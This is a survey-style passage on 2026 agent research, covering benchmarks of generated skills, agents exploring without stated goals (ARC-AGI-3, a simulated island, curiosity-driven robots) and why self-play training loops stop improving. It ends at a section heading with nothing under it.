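*SkillGenBench* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five methods of generating skills, each with six models. The generator receives a code repository or a collection of documents, but never the hidden tests. The same agent then uses all the skills, which separates the quality of a skill from its generator's ability to solve the task. The benchmark has 187 tasks, and the agent gets three attempts at each.

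Without a skill, the agent solved 13.8% of the repository tasks and 23.4% of the document tasks. With generated skills, the averages for the five methods ranged from 10.8% to 14.4% on repository tasks and from 21.4% to 25.0% on document tasks. These differences are too small to show that any method reliably helped, since the uncertainty for a single model and method was about five percentage points in either direction. Skills written before the generator was given the task were generally weaker.

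Well-organised skills weren't necessarily useful. Zhou and colleagues scored the skills for features such as clear procedures, setup instructions and links to the source material. SkillSeekers had the lowest overall score for these features but the best average results in use. For repository tasks, 53% of the classified failures involved missing software or errors when running code. Testing the skills in their intended environment would presumably have exposed many of these problems.

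Some of the five methods revise their skills, so revision evidently isn't enough if it doesn't reveal what the hidden tests will require. When building the benchmark, Zhou and colleagues used test results to refine a reference skill for each task, and they reworked or replaced tasks that the agent couldn't solve with it. A workable skill therefore existed for each task, but its author had much better feedback than the methods under test.

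Two finance benchmarks gave similar results. *FinSkillBench* (2026) gives an agent 12 turns to write a skill, reload it and solve the original task. These skills usually didn't improve performance. They might help more if the agent could test and correct them over several tasks, but the benchmark doesn't include that condition.

*Knowledge or Calculator?* (2026) reports an average score of 0.366 without skills, 0.371 with self-generated skills and 0.528 with curated ones. The difference between the first two is small enough to be chance. Curated skills raised the score most in portfolio construction (by 0.278) and risk management (by 0.218), where they contained calculation programs that their authors had already validated. The gain in fundamental analysis was only 0.054. Without a tested program to run, an agent has to write one correctly from a description of the method.

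Generated skills can also do well when the system that writes them tests them first. The system in *SkillGen* (2026) builds skills from past attempts and tests them on a separate set of examples. On new tasks, these skills raised the average accuracy of each of the eight models in the study by 3.3 to 10.1 points.

### Does feedback matter more than authorship?

The best evidence that feedback matters comes from comparing skills that a model writes with and without it. *FreeEvolve* (2026) makes this comparison for a skill that guides an agent in improving other skills. A model produced one version by rewriting the original without seeing any results, and a process that learned from execution produced another. The second version did better than the first in every environment tested and beat the original by 6.9 points on average. Together with SkillEvolver's results, this makes it likely that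 lack of feedback is a major reason self-generated skills fail.

These studies don't show that authorship hardly matters, because none of them compares human-written skills with and without testing. The curated skills in SkillsBench were among the better ones publicly available, and reviewers had tried them on agents. An untested skill from an average author might help much less. Human authors with access to Skill∞'s practice results might also once again write better skills than agents do.

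The knowledge of a skill's author also seems to matter, apart from any feedback. GPT 5.2 gained 7.2 points in Yan and colleagues' experiment from skills it had written without any practice, so feedback isn't always necessary. Documents helped OpenSkill about as much as practice tests did. In cybersecurity, science and finance, Skill∞ still trailed the human-curated skills after several rounds of revision, perhaps because failed attempts show that something is wrong but don't supply the specialist knowledge needed to fix it.

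The quality of the feedback matters too. The agents that, on average, outperformed human-curated skills had practised against verifiers that people had written for closely related tasks. OpenSkill, which used tests built from public documents, came close to the human-curated skills but did not outperform them.

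## What do agents do when nobody states a goal?

Du and colleagues never told their agent how to win Slay the Spire, but the game's designers had defined winning, and the agent could make progress by finding out what it was. An agent in a world with no win condition has a harder problem, because it also has to decide what is worth doing. Experiments with hidden goals mostly test how well a model can investigate an unfamiliar environment. When there is no goal at all, the results depend much more on which model is used.

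### Games without instructions

In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs AI benchmarks and competitions, released ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 puzzle games that people designed by hand. Each game is shown on a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells, and the player can press a few keys or select a cell. ARC Prize describes the games as having "no instructions, no rules, and no stated goals" in *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

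The prompt printed in the technical paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) includes the words "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The model is therefore given the goal of winning, but has to discover what winning involves and what each key does.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level on their first attempt. The announcement's claim that humans score 100% therefore means that some people could finish each game, though a typical person wouldn't necessarily finish them all.

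The score for a level depends on how many actions the agent needs. If the middle-ranked person among those who finished took $h$ actions and the agent took $a$, the level score is

$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2,$$

with a cap on the credit for beating the human figure. If $h$ is 10, an agent that takes 20 actions scores 25%, and one that takes 50 scores 4%. The foundation stops the agent at five times the human count. Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can reason for as long as it likes between them.

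At launch, the four models in the technical paper scored between 0.1% and 0.5%. The scoring formula slightly understates their progress. In a game with five levels, the first counts for only a fifteenth of the total, so an agent that finished the first level of every game at the slowest permitted pace would score about 0.3%. Even so, these models clearly made almost no progress.

### How the early models failed

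ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 recordings of two later models that did no better, scoring 0.43% and 0.18%. Most often, a model noticed what an action did but didn't work out what the action was for. In one game, Opus 4.7 learned by its fourth step that one key rotated a container, and by its sixth that another poured paint. It never worked out that it had to rotate the container and then pour the paint to reproduce a target picture.

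The models also mistook the games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as Breakout, the arcade game with a bat and ball, and spent its moves testing rules that didn't apply.

Even winning a level could mislead a model. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of another game in 37 actions under the false assumption that clicking teleported its character. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, but Opus kept clicking on the targets. The signal that it had completed the first level was accurate, but Opus could not tell from it which of its assumptions were right.

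Some failures may have been due more to the harness. On a variant of one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0% with no special harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University, which let the model run code to search its record of past moves. But on another game it scored 0% both with and without the Duke harness. The foundation concluded that specially built harnesses don't carry over reliably to new games, and that scores achieved with them partly reflect the work of the people who built them.

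### GPT-6 Astra's results

By September 2026, six months after the benchmark's launch, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had nearly solved it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% in the standard harness, where the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The model scored 99.9% in a second harness, which also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long histories.

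Preserving Astra's reasoning between moves mattered more than increasing its reasoning effort. With preserved reasoning, it scored at least 96.7% at every effort setting, compared with 17.5% to 62.7% in the standard harness. A model that has worked out a game's rules can evidently still lose if it has to work them out again a few moves later.

At its maximum effort setting in the second harness, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many per level on average. The foundation had expected people to keep their advantage in the number of actions used, because it thought an AI that could solve a game might still need far more exploration than a person.

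Astra's notes help show how it did this. For each game, it invented a compact notation to record where things were, what the controls did and what to do next. One plan, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", lists changes to coloured mechanisms in order. In a separate test with a code interpreter, Astra wrote small programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it started with a program for finding routes, then added others for combat, for predicting the guards' patrols and for comparing its predictions with what happened. The earlier models had lacked this kind of check on their theories.

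These scores don't show how much practice on similar games helped Astra. The foundation suspects that developers' training data had thoroughly covered the two earlier ARC benchmarks, by accident or on purpose. As evidence, it cites a Gemini 3 transcript in which the model used the benchmark's numbering of colours although the prompt never mentioned it. To guard against this, the foundation keeps 110 of the new games private and deliberately made them different from the public ones.

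Whatever Astra's training was, the design of the games helped it a lot. Their designers split each one into levels, made the first an easy tutorial and had the game signal when a level was complete. The rules are deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same effect. People had also shown that every game was solvable, so an agent that fails can safely assume a solution exists and keep looking, an assumption that isn't safe for most problems outside a game.

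### Training agents to explore first

An agent that has to discover its goal uses many moves to gather information that may turn out to be useless. Developers can train agents to explore this way, but they need some way to reward exploration before there is a task.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Agents for Spontaneous, Reward-Free Self-Evolution via World Knowledge Exploration*, trained agents to explore a website before anyone asked about it and to write a guide for later use. During training, the reward for a guide $K$ was the improvement it produced:

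$$R(K) = \text{success rate with } K - \text{success rate without } K.$$

The measurement used 600 questions with known answers, covering 20 websites. For example, if an agent answers 6 of a site's 30 questions correctly without a guide and 12 with one, the guide earns a reward of $0.4 - 0.2 = 0.2$.

Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro first wrote three guides for each site, and the model being trained learned to imitate the exploration that had led to the best one. In two more rounds, that model wrote guides itself and trained on its own most useful attempts, after which it needed no reward to explore.

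On the WebWalker benchmark, Qwen3-30B answered 22.0% of questions without a guide and 40.9% with guides written by its trained version. Before training, the model's guides lowered the score to 19.5%, even when it was given detailed instructions on how to explore. Guides written by Gemini, the trained version's teacher, raised the score to only 29.9%.

The agent is "reward-free" only after training. During training, it learned from human-labelled questions to record facts that help answer later questions about a site. The team also gave the agent a map of each website, with the pages grouped by address and ranked by their links. The map is much less help than a list of tasks, but it still gives the agent some guidance.

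*Look Before You Leap* (2026) also suggests that agents need separate training to explore usefully. Its agents earned a reward for covering exploration checkpoints, with no task to complete. Across three environments, agents with this training did better on later tasks when they could explore first. Agents trained only on tasks mostly gained little from exploring first, or did worse.

### Agents left without a task

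A few teams have also removed the later task. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) gave Qwen3-4B the ability to run code and read and write files, and told it to propose its own task whenever the user didn't supply one. It usually solved its tasks but chose them poorly. Over several runs it made a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a prime-number checker and several programs for recognising square numbers. These are stock programming exercises, and the researchers attribute them to patterns in the training data.

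The agent also repeated itself, often because it hadn't recorded that a task was finished and so proposed it again in the next run. Telling it to save each task with its actions and outcome gave the most varied results. It explored its folder only if the prompt encouraged this, and then often got stuck rereading the same files. A user could steer it towards newer ideas, but it didn't save the advice and soon returned to its earlier behaviour. This was an informal study of a small model, so it is weak evidence of what stronger models would do.

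Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, tested six leading models of the time, running each three times. The prompt included the words "You have no external task and can do what you want". The models could store memories and message a human operator, but had no way to act on anything else. Each run lasted ten cycles, and the output of each cycle fed into the next.

All six runs with OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 turned into projects. In one, o3 first reviewed what it knew about ant colonies, then devised a route-finding algorithm in which simulated ants leave warnings as well as trails. It wrote a program to test the idea but couldn't run it, and found four bugs by reasoning through the code. All three runs with Claude Opus 4.1 produced philosophical writing about the model's own nature. Other models experimented on themselves. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, incorrectly predicted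 its first action in the next cycle.

Szeider concludes that these tendencies are highly specific to the model. That is probably right, but three runs per model isn't many, and the low-randomness settings would make repeated runs more alike. The prompt also described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and as existing in cycles, which may have encouraged it to write about its own existence. Szeider doesn't claim that the models are conscious, and the study didn't test whether they got better at anything.

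Agents meant for everyday use usually have less freedom. In one demonstration, *GenericAgent* started working after its user had been away for 30 minutes. Without being given a task, it chose from built-in routines for inspecting the system and improving itself. Its policy allowed reports, new tools and reversible maintenance, and prohibited payments, publishing and destructive changes.

### Thirty hours on an island

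Cloos and colleagues tested what agents do without a task and whether they learn from what they do. They gave each of 13 agents, all running Claude Opus 4.7 in the coding assistant Claude Code, a body on its own copy of a simulated island. The island has hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring, but no score. The agents read text descriptions of their surroundings and could move, jump, and carry or throw objects. Every hour the island and the model's context reset, but the agent kept its notes. Whenever an agent stopped, software prompted it to continue.

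Over 30 hours, the agents built towers, climbed hills and invented games. One arranged ten cubes as bowling pins and rolled the rock at them. Another made a new picture on the ground in each of 25 consecutive sessions, including an anchor, an hourglass and a sailboat. A third celebrated a 50-catch juggling record, then noticed that the catches had happened too fast to be real, cancelled the record and tried again under stricter rules. Cloos and colleagues argue that this behaviour meets several classical criteria for play, such as self-imposed rules and repetition with variation, but they leave open whether the agents experience anything like fun.

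The researchers then gave each agent one hour on each of several assigned tasks and compared it with new agents that had never seen the island.

| Task | After 30 hours | New agents |
|---|---:|---:|
| Built more than two five-block towers | 8 of 13 | 2 of 13 |
| Average number of objects placed on the highest point | 10.3 | 3.5 |
| Failed to throw a block onto the highest point from the ground | 3 of 13 | More than half |

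On a fourth task, building the tallest possible tower, the two groups scored about the same. The model's weights hadn't changed, so any learning had to be in the notes.

The researchers confirmed this by deleting parts of the notes. Twelve cubes are enough for only two five-block towers, but throwing the rock hard creates more cubes. When the researchers erased every mention of this trick from one agent's notes, its average fell from six towers to two, while its other scores stayed the same. Another agent had wrongly written that it couldn't stack blocks reliably by placing them and should throw them instead. Deleting that note made the agent's towers taller. The agents rarely deleted anything themselves, so a mistake in the notes can last as long as a discovery.

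Six agents also discovered that a block thrown mid-jump picks up the speed of the jump and goes much higher, which the island's designers hadn't known was possible. One agent that had landed a block on the highest point in 60 seconds took 19 minutes to do it again without its notes on this technique.

This is good evidence that an agent can learn useful things without a task, a reward or a demonstration. It doesn't show that free play is an efficient way to learn, because the comparison group had no experience of the island. Agents that had spent 30 hours on assigned building and throwing exercises might have done better. The assigned tasks also suited what the island made possible. Its designers had put in the cube-making rock to see whether agents would find it.

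The agents' instructions described them as "naturally curious" and easily bored, which is close to giving them a goal. Five agents given a much shorter prompt without this description still took up a similar range of activities. Changing the model had a far larger effect. Only one of five GPT-5.5 agents recorded building a tower, and none of five Kimi K2.6 agents recorded laying out a pattern, although all ten had the description in their instructions. The GPT-5.5 agents spent more of their time resting or organising their files. Along with Szeider's results, this suggests that a model's training largely determines what it does when nobody gives it a task.

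### Choosing goals by learning progress

Researchers call an agent autotelic if it generates, selects and pursues its own goals. The islanders might qualify, but nothing in their design directed them towards goals that would teach them something. Other autotelic agents have a rule for choosing such goals. One well-studied rule is to practise the tasks on which performance is changing fastest.

Self-play systems such as R-Zero favour tasks that the solver gets right about half the time. This usually works, but on some tasks, such as guessing coin tosses, the success rate stays at 50% however much the solver practises. Selecting tasks by learning progress avoids this problem because it measures the change in the success rate.

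It is hard to measure when there are thousands of goals, because repeatedly testing every one would take longer than the training. Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, had a language model learn to predict its agent's chance of success at each goal. If $C_t(g)$ is the current prediction for goal $g$ and $C_{t-N}(g)$ is an earlier one, the estimated progress is

$$|C_t(g) - C_{t-N}(g)|.$$

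The absolute value means that a falling success rate also attracts practice, so the agent returns to things it is forgetting. Suppose it has four goals:

| Goal | Earlier | Now | Progress | Share of practice |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Pick up water | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 0% |
| Grow a plant | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 75% |
| Raise a herbivore | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 25% |
| Raise a lion with no water available | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

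The agent has mastered the first goal and can't achieve the last, so it ignores both. In practice, MAGELLAN also picks some goals at random, in case one that looked impossible has become learnable. By the end of training, it picks at random 20% of the time. In this example, the agent would then spend 65% of its practice on the plant, 25% on the herbivore and 5% on each of the other two goals.

MAGELLAN's predictions also carry over between similar goals. After the agent learns to grow one plant, the estimate rises for other plants it has never tried. Gaven and colleagues tested this in Little-Zoo, a text game, with 25,000 goals. About 80% were impossible, and only about 25 involved raising a carnivore, the hardest kind, so an agent choosing at random would attempt one of these about once in a thousand tries.

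MAGELLAN was the only method to reach a 90% success rate on every kind of goal without experts first sorting the goals into groups. A version with expert groups learned faster, largely because it could discard the impossible goals together. The agent was a small language model with 248 million parameters, and the goals in its test world, Little-Zoo, fall into natural families. The researchers also supplied the list of goals and the test for success, so the agent chose which goals to practise next but didn't invent any.

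As goals become more complicated, each one can take so many steps that an agent rarely succeeds even once. *HERAKLES* (Carta, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by pairing a language model with a small, fast network. The language model breaks a goal into subgoals that the network can already achieve, and the network carries them out. When the pair reaches the larger goal, the network trains on the whole sequence of actions. It eventually learns to reach that goal directly, and the language model can then use that goal as one step towards a harder one. Voyager's stored programs build on each other in much the same way, but Voyager left GPT-4 unchanged, whereas HERAKLES trains both the language model and the network. Carta and colleagues assume that some other system has already produced the goals and their rewards.

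### Robots that practise before they have a job

In *Playful Agentic Robot Learning*, Zhang, Ge and colleagues (2026) let a robot agent invent its own exercises. In their system, RATs, language models look at a simulated scene, suggest things to try, write programs to control the robot, and judge from the results whether each attempt worked. The system saves successful programs in a library of skills.

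RATs chooses among the suggested tasks by multiplying two numbers. The first measures novelty and is the average of $1/\sqrt{N+1}$ over all the pairings of an object with a skill in a task, where $N$ is how often the robot has tried that pairing. The second is $4r(1-r)$, where $r$ is the estimated success rate of the skills involved. It equals 1 when $r$ is one half and falls to 0 for skills that always or never work.

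If the robot has never tried to lift a particular bowl, but its lifting skill works 90% of the time, lifting the bowl scores $1 \times 0.36 = 0.36$. Opening a drawer that it has tried three times, with a skill that works half the time, scores $0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$, so the robot practises opening the drawer. Unlike MAGELLAN, this formula doesn't measure whether practice is helping, but the novelty term gradually steers the robot away from things it has tried many times.

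After 50 rounds of play, RATs solved 43.8% of new tasks in LIBERO-PRO, a simulator for robot arms, compared with 23.2% for a simpler agent that hadn't played. In a second simulator, MolmoSpaces, the success rate rose from 21% to 38%. But RATs also plans, checks and retries its work more thoroughly during the test, so a further experiment in LIBERO-PRO separated the effect of this from the effect of play.

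| Practice beforehand | Simpler agent (%) | Full RATs system (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 23.2 | 36.3 |
| Random tasks | 24.7 | 38.3 |
| Tasks chosen by the formula | 32.3 | 44.3 |

Play added 8 or 9 points, and the better test-time system added 12 or 13. Random practice added only 1.5 to 2 points, so most of the benefit of play came from choosing the exercises well.

The skills also helped somewhat elsewhere. In a third simulator that the robot had never played in, they raised the simpler agent's average from 40.3% to 49.1%. Its successes at lifting an object with two arms rose from 5 to 17 out of 50, even though it had practised with only one arm. Successes at passing an object between two arms fell from 12 to 10, and a nut-assembly task failed every time with or without the skills. On a real robot, successes rose from 24 to 31 in 80 attempts with the skills, a difference small enough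 to be chance.

People chose the simulators, wrote the scoring formula and supplied the basic functions for seeing and moving. Through play, the robot can combine these functions in new ways, but it can't learn a movement that none of them allows, such as a delicate finger movement.

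## Why do self-directed training loops stop improving?

Self-play lets a language model generate unlimited practice tasks, yet the gains usually stop within a few rounds. Some loops fail because their answer keys are wrong, but loops with a reliable check can stall too. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, ran self-play on Absolute Zero's coding tasks, where running the code in Python gives the correct answers. The solver still got worse, and the proposer's problems narrowed to a few patterns.

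Researchers have three main explanations. The base model may limit what training can achieve, the proposer may drift into a narrow range of tasks, or the loop may stop giving the model anything new to learn. All three could be true at once, but they need different fixes.

### What pass@k measures

To look for a ceiling, researchers give a model many attempts at each problem. The measure they use, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, then

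$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a pass@1 of 1% but a pass@256 of about 92%. A large $k$ therefore reveals problems that a model can solve but rarely does.

Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 1% of the time. Training raises its success rate to 90% on the first problem and lowers it to 0.01% on the second. Average pass@1 rises from 1% to 45%, while average pass@256 falls from 92% to 51%. The trained model is much more useful to someone who wants a single answer, but it rarely solves the second problem even in 256 attempts, whereas the base model usually did.

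### Evidence for a ceiling

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs?*, found this pattern in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. Models trained with RLVR beat their base models on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them when each had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In a separate training run, the single-attempt success rate on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

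With enough attempts, a model will sometimes reach the right number through bad reasoning. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved. They found at least one solution with correct reasoning for 24 of 25 problems from GSM8K, a set of school-level problems. For AIME 2024, a much harder competition, they found one for five of six problems, excluding one ambiguous case. Lucky guesses are also unlikely to explain the coding results, since a program has to pass every unit test.

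The totals don't show which problems a model gains or loses the ability to solve, so Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) compared models question by question in *The Invisible Leash*. In the comparisons below, they gave each model at least 1,024 attempts per question, and often several thousand.

| Model after RLVR | Solved before and after | Gained | Lost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
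| Nemotron-1-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| Nemotron-1-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |

Every model lost more questions than it gained, although the difference for the last one is small enough to be due to chance. The larger models lost very few, but they also had little room to gain because their base models already solved most of the questions.

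Training mainly improved reliability. On a hard graph-colouring task, ProRL, a model trained for an unusually long time, succeeded on 96% of first attempts, compared with 12% for its base model, but both solved every problem when given 2,048 attempts. On a task about counting legs, ProRL succeeded on 28% of first attempts and the base model on 4%, but after 1,024 attempts the base model had solved 40% of the problems and ProRL only 30%.

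Demonstrations can evidently teach a model methods that it doesn't find through its own practice. Yue and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model trained on solutions from the stronger DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model whether the two were given few or many attempts per problem. Wu and colleagues trained one base model on the same dataset either by fine-tuning on worked solutions or by reinforcement learning, then gave each version 256 attempts per problem. Fine-tuning maintained or increased the number of problems solved on all six benchmarks, while reinforcement learning reduced it on four.

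These experiments used tasks that people had chosen. In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) ran the same test on Absolute Zero, in which the model writes its own tasks, using coding models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. Self-play improved the scores when the models had few attempts. With many attempts, the base models scored higher, though the difference was not statistically significant.

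The proposer's questions got harder during training, so a lack of difficult tasks probably didn't cause the plateau. Chae and colleagues also changed the proposer's reward to favour tasks that the solver gets right half the time, as R-Zero does. This lowered final accuracy by 2%. The result comes from one system and two small models, but it suggests that adjusting task difficulty alone won't get a loop past its plateau.

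### Is the ceiling mathematical or practical?

There is also a formal argument for the ceiling. In simplified form, each step of reinforcement learning multiplies the probability of every answer by a weight and then rescales:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_t(y\mid x)\,w_t(y,x)}{Z_t(x)}.$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y$ is an answer, $w_t$ is larger for better-rewarded answers, and $Z_t$ makes the probabilities add up to one. An answer that starts with a probability of zero stays at zero, however large its weight. Chae and colleagues take this argument from the original version of *The Invisible Leash* and apply it to both the proposer and the solver. Letting the model choose its questions doesn't change the conclusion, because the solver still updates in the same way.

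The reasoning is valid, but the premise rarely applies. A language model normally gives every token a probability above zero, so every finite answer has some chance of appearing. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this in their revised version, which changes the subtitle from "Why RLVR May Not Escape Its Origin" to "Why RLVR May or May Not Escape Its Origin". The remaining limit is practical. If the right answer has a one-in-a-billion chance, the model will almost certainly never produce it in training and so never earn a reward for it.

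Chae and colleagues give a second version of the argument, which covers answers that are merely very unlikely. In this version, one update can multiply the total probability of such answers by at most some factor $C$. But these increases can compound over a whole run. If $C$ were 1.1, a hundred updates could multiply the probability by almost 14,000.

The simplified update also doesn't explain why models lose the ability to solve some problems. Wu and colleagues prove that if training could reweight the answers to each question separately, expected pass@k would never fall for any $k$, so the losses must come from something this idealised version leaves out. A likely cause is that the model uses the same weights for all questions, so training on one changes its answers to others. Shared weights could also help, since practice on easy problems might make the solution to a harder one more likely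 before the model has ever found it.

### Training that gets past the base model

Several experiments show gains on problems that the base model never solved. *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) tested a model that handles both images and text on mazes. The base model never solved a maze with at least five steps or two turns in up to 512 attempts. After RLVR, it solved about 10% of the two-turn mazes, and the route length it could handle rose from two steps to about six.

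*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked mathematics problems that the base model had failed 256 times. A fair number became solvable during training, including some from a benchmark not used in training. But as training continued, the model also lost the ability to solve other problems, which offset more and more of these gains.

It is less clear that longer training solves this. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) argues that models first exploit what they know, which can narrow their abilities, and that prolonged training then encourages exploration and expands them. Wu and colleagues' results suggest that this expansion does not always happen. After prolonged training, ProRL had stopped solving more than three questions for each new one it solved. In another run, the share of Olympiad problems solved within 256 attempts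 fell from 88.0% to 79.7% over 300 steps, and temporary gains on two other benchmarks disappeared.

A model learns nothing from a problem it always fails, so *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that the model needs some outside structure, such as a curriculum, before the reward can help. Suppose a model has a 1-in-100,000 chance of solving a problem on each attempt and makes attempts in groups of eight. It would need about 12,500 groups, on average, to solve the problem once. If practice on related, easier problems raised that chance to 1 in 100, about one group in 13 would contain a success.

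The ceiling therefore depends on the training as well as the base model. A ceiling would explain why a self-play loop levels off, but not why some loops end up much worse than they were at their peak.

### How the tasks become narrower

Reinforcement learning makes rewarded answers more likely, which tends to make a model's output less varied. In Absolute Zero, Chae and colleagues found that entropy, a measure of this variety, fell during training. The smaller model kept more of its entropy when they left the proposer untrained. Lower entropy only partly explains why models lose the ability to solve some problems. Yue and colleagues raised the randomness of a trained model's output until its entropy matched the base model's, and the base model still solved more problems when both had many attempts.

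In self-play, when the proposer's questions become less varied, the solver also has a narrower range of problems to practise. To prevent this, R-Zero penalises questions whose wording resembles others in the same batch. But a proposer can avoid the penalty by changing only the story. One question might ask how many chickens and rabbits there are if they have 35 heads and 94 legs, and another might ask about 35 motorcycles and cars with 94 wheels. Both are solved with the same equations, $x+y=35$ and $2x+4y=94$.

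In *R-Diverse*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to compare R-Zero's new questions with the most similar ones from earlier rounds. The share it judged equivalent to an earlier question rose from 71% to 84%, even though the penalty for similar wording was falling. With Qwen3-4B, R-Zero's average mathematics score dropped from 49.1 after three rounds to 42.9 after five, almost back to the untrained model's 42.6.

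The R-Diverse system compares questions by the reasoning they require. A separate coding model turns each question into a short Python program with generic variable names, so a question about chickens and one about motorcycles should produce nearly the same program if they require the same reasoning. The proposer loses reward if the program resembles others from the current round or any earlier one. The solver also repeats some old questions so that it doesn't lose the ability to answer them.

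With these changes, the share of repeated questions fell from 59% to 53%, and the mathematics score rose every round, reaching 52.6 after the fifth. The final score was 49.6 without the penalty and practice based on earlier rounds, and 50.5 without the comparison of programs. People still wrote none of the questions, but the researchers decided what counted as a repeat. Their method also depends on being able to express a question as code.

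Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*, tried a cruder approach, blocking a random 15% or 25% of the proposer's tokens for each batch of questions, apart from those needed for formatting. If "rabbits" is unavailable in one batch and "legs" in the next, the proposer can't keep using the same template. Dineen and colleagues compare this to the rules of a game, which help keep self-play productive by restricting the available moves.

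In ordinary R-Zero, most of the narrowing happened between the first and second rounds. With 4-billion-parameter models, the average share of the solver's answers that agreed rose from 0.50 to 0.86, so many questions had become too easy to be useful. Measures of repeated wording hardly changed, and a developer watching only those would have missed the problem.

The benefit of blocking tokens depended on the model's size. The table shows the solver's average score on six mathematics benchmarks after five rounds.

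| Tokens blocked | 4-billion-parameter models | 8-billion-parameter models |
|---|---:|---:|
| No training | 30.1 | 38.9 |
| None | 38.3 | 39.4 |
| 15% | 39.3 | 41.1 |
| 25% | 36.5 | 43.8 |

Five ordinary training rounds barely improved the larger model, but blocking 25% of the tokens raised its score by 4.4 points. The smaller model gained a point with 15% blocked but did worse with 25%, perhaps because it couldn't write good questions with so many tokens unavailable. Blocking tokens also lowered the score by 1.4 points when an 8-billion-parameter proposer wrote questions for a 4-billion-parameter solver.

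Dineen and colleagues tested whether more varied questions helped only by changing the answers the solver generated for its own training. They took each proposer's questions from the final round, kept those whose answers another model confirmed, and trained a fresh 4-billion-parameter model on each set. The model scored 41.3 with questions from the token-blocking proposer and 38.2 with questions from the ordinary one. This is good evidence that narrow tasks hold the solver back even when the answers are reliable.

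### Can a loop run out of information?

Varied tasks still might not teach a model anything. There is even an argument that a model training on its own output can't learn at all. Let $W$ be the model's weights, $D$ the data it generates from them and $X$ any fact about the outside world. A standard result in information theory, the data-processing inequality, gives

$$I(X;D)\le I(X;W),$$

where $I$ measures how much one thing reveals about another. The generated data can't reveal more about the world than the weights already contain.

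Liu and colleagues accept that a closed loop creates no new information in this sense, but reply that the theory leaves out the work it takes to use information. For example, factoring 10,403 into 101 and 103 takes longer than multiplying them, even though 10,403 completely determines its prime factors. A proposer can multiply two primes and give the solver the product to factor. The solver may then learn a method that was only implicit in the rules of arithmetic.

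An environment can carry out computations for a model or give it new information. Python can run a program whose output the model might get wrong, but that output follows from the program. A document or a physical measurement can supply a fact that no amount of computation could recover from the model's weights.

To measure what a limited learner could get from a dataset, Liu and colleagues use *epiplexity*, a quantity that Finzi and colleagues introduced earlier in 2026. It begins with the shortest combined description of the data $X$, made up of a model $P$ and whatever that model fails to predict:

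$$P^\star=\underset{P\,\in\,\mathcal P_{C,T}}{\arg\min}\;\big(L(P)-\mathbb E[\log P(X)]\big).$$

Here $L(P)$ is the length of the model's description, and $\mathcal P_{C,T}$ is the set of models that use at most $C$ parameters and $T$ computation. The description length of the best model, $L(P^\star)$, is the epiplexity, or learnable information. The other term measures what still looks like noise to a learner within those limits. An agent that builds the same tower every day produces little learnable information and little noise, while television static is nearly all noise.

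In practice, the researchers train a model on the data and record how well it predicts each token $Z_i$ when it first sees it. They then compare this with the predictions of the fully trained model:

$$\sum_i\left(\log\frac{1}{P_i(Z_i)}-\log\frac{1}{P_{\text{final}}(Z_i)}\right).$$

If the model gives a token a probability of 1/8 at first and 1/2 after training, that token contributes $3-1=2$ bits. A fair coin toss contributes nothing, because the probability should be 1/2 both times.

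During self-play on Absolute Zero's tasks, the amount of learnable information fluctuated sharply instead of rising steadily. Tasks that involved working out a program from examples contained much more of it than tasks that involved predicting a program's input or output. Liu and colleagues describe these experiments as small and diagnostic. They also warn that some learnable structure may be irrelevant to the task, so a higher value doesn't guarantee a more capable model.

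### Three proposed remedies

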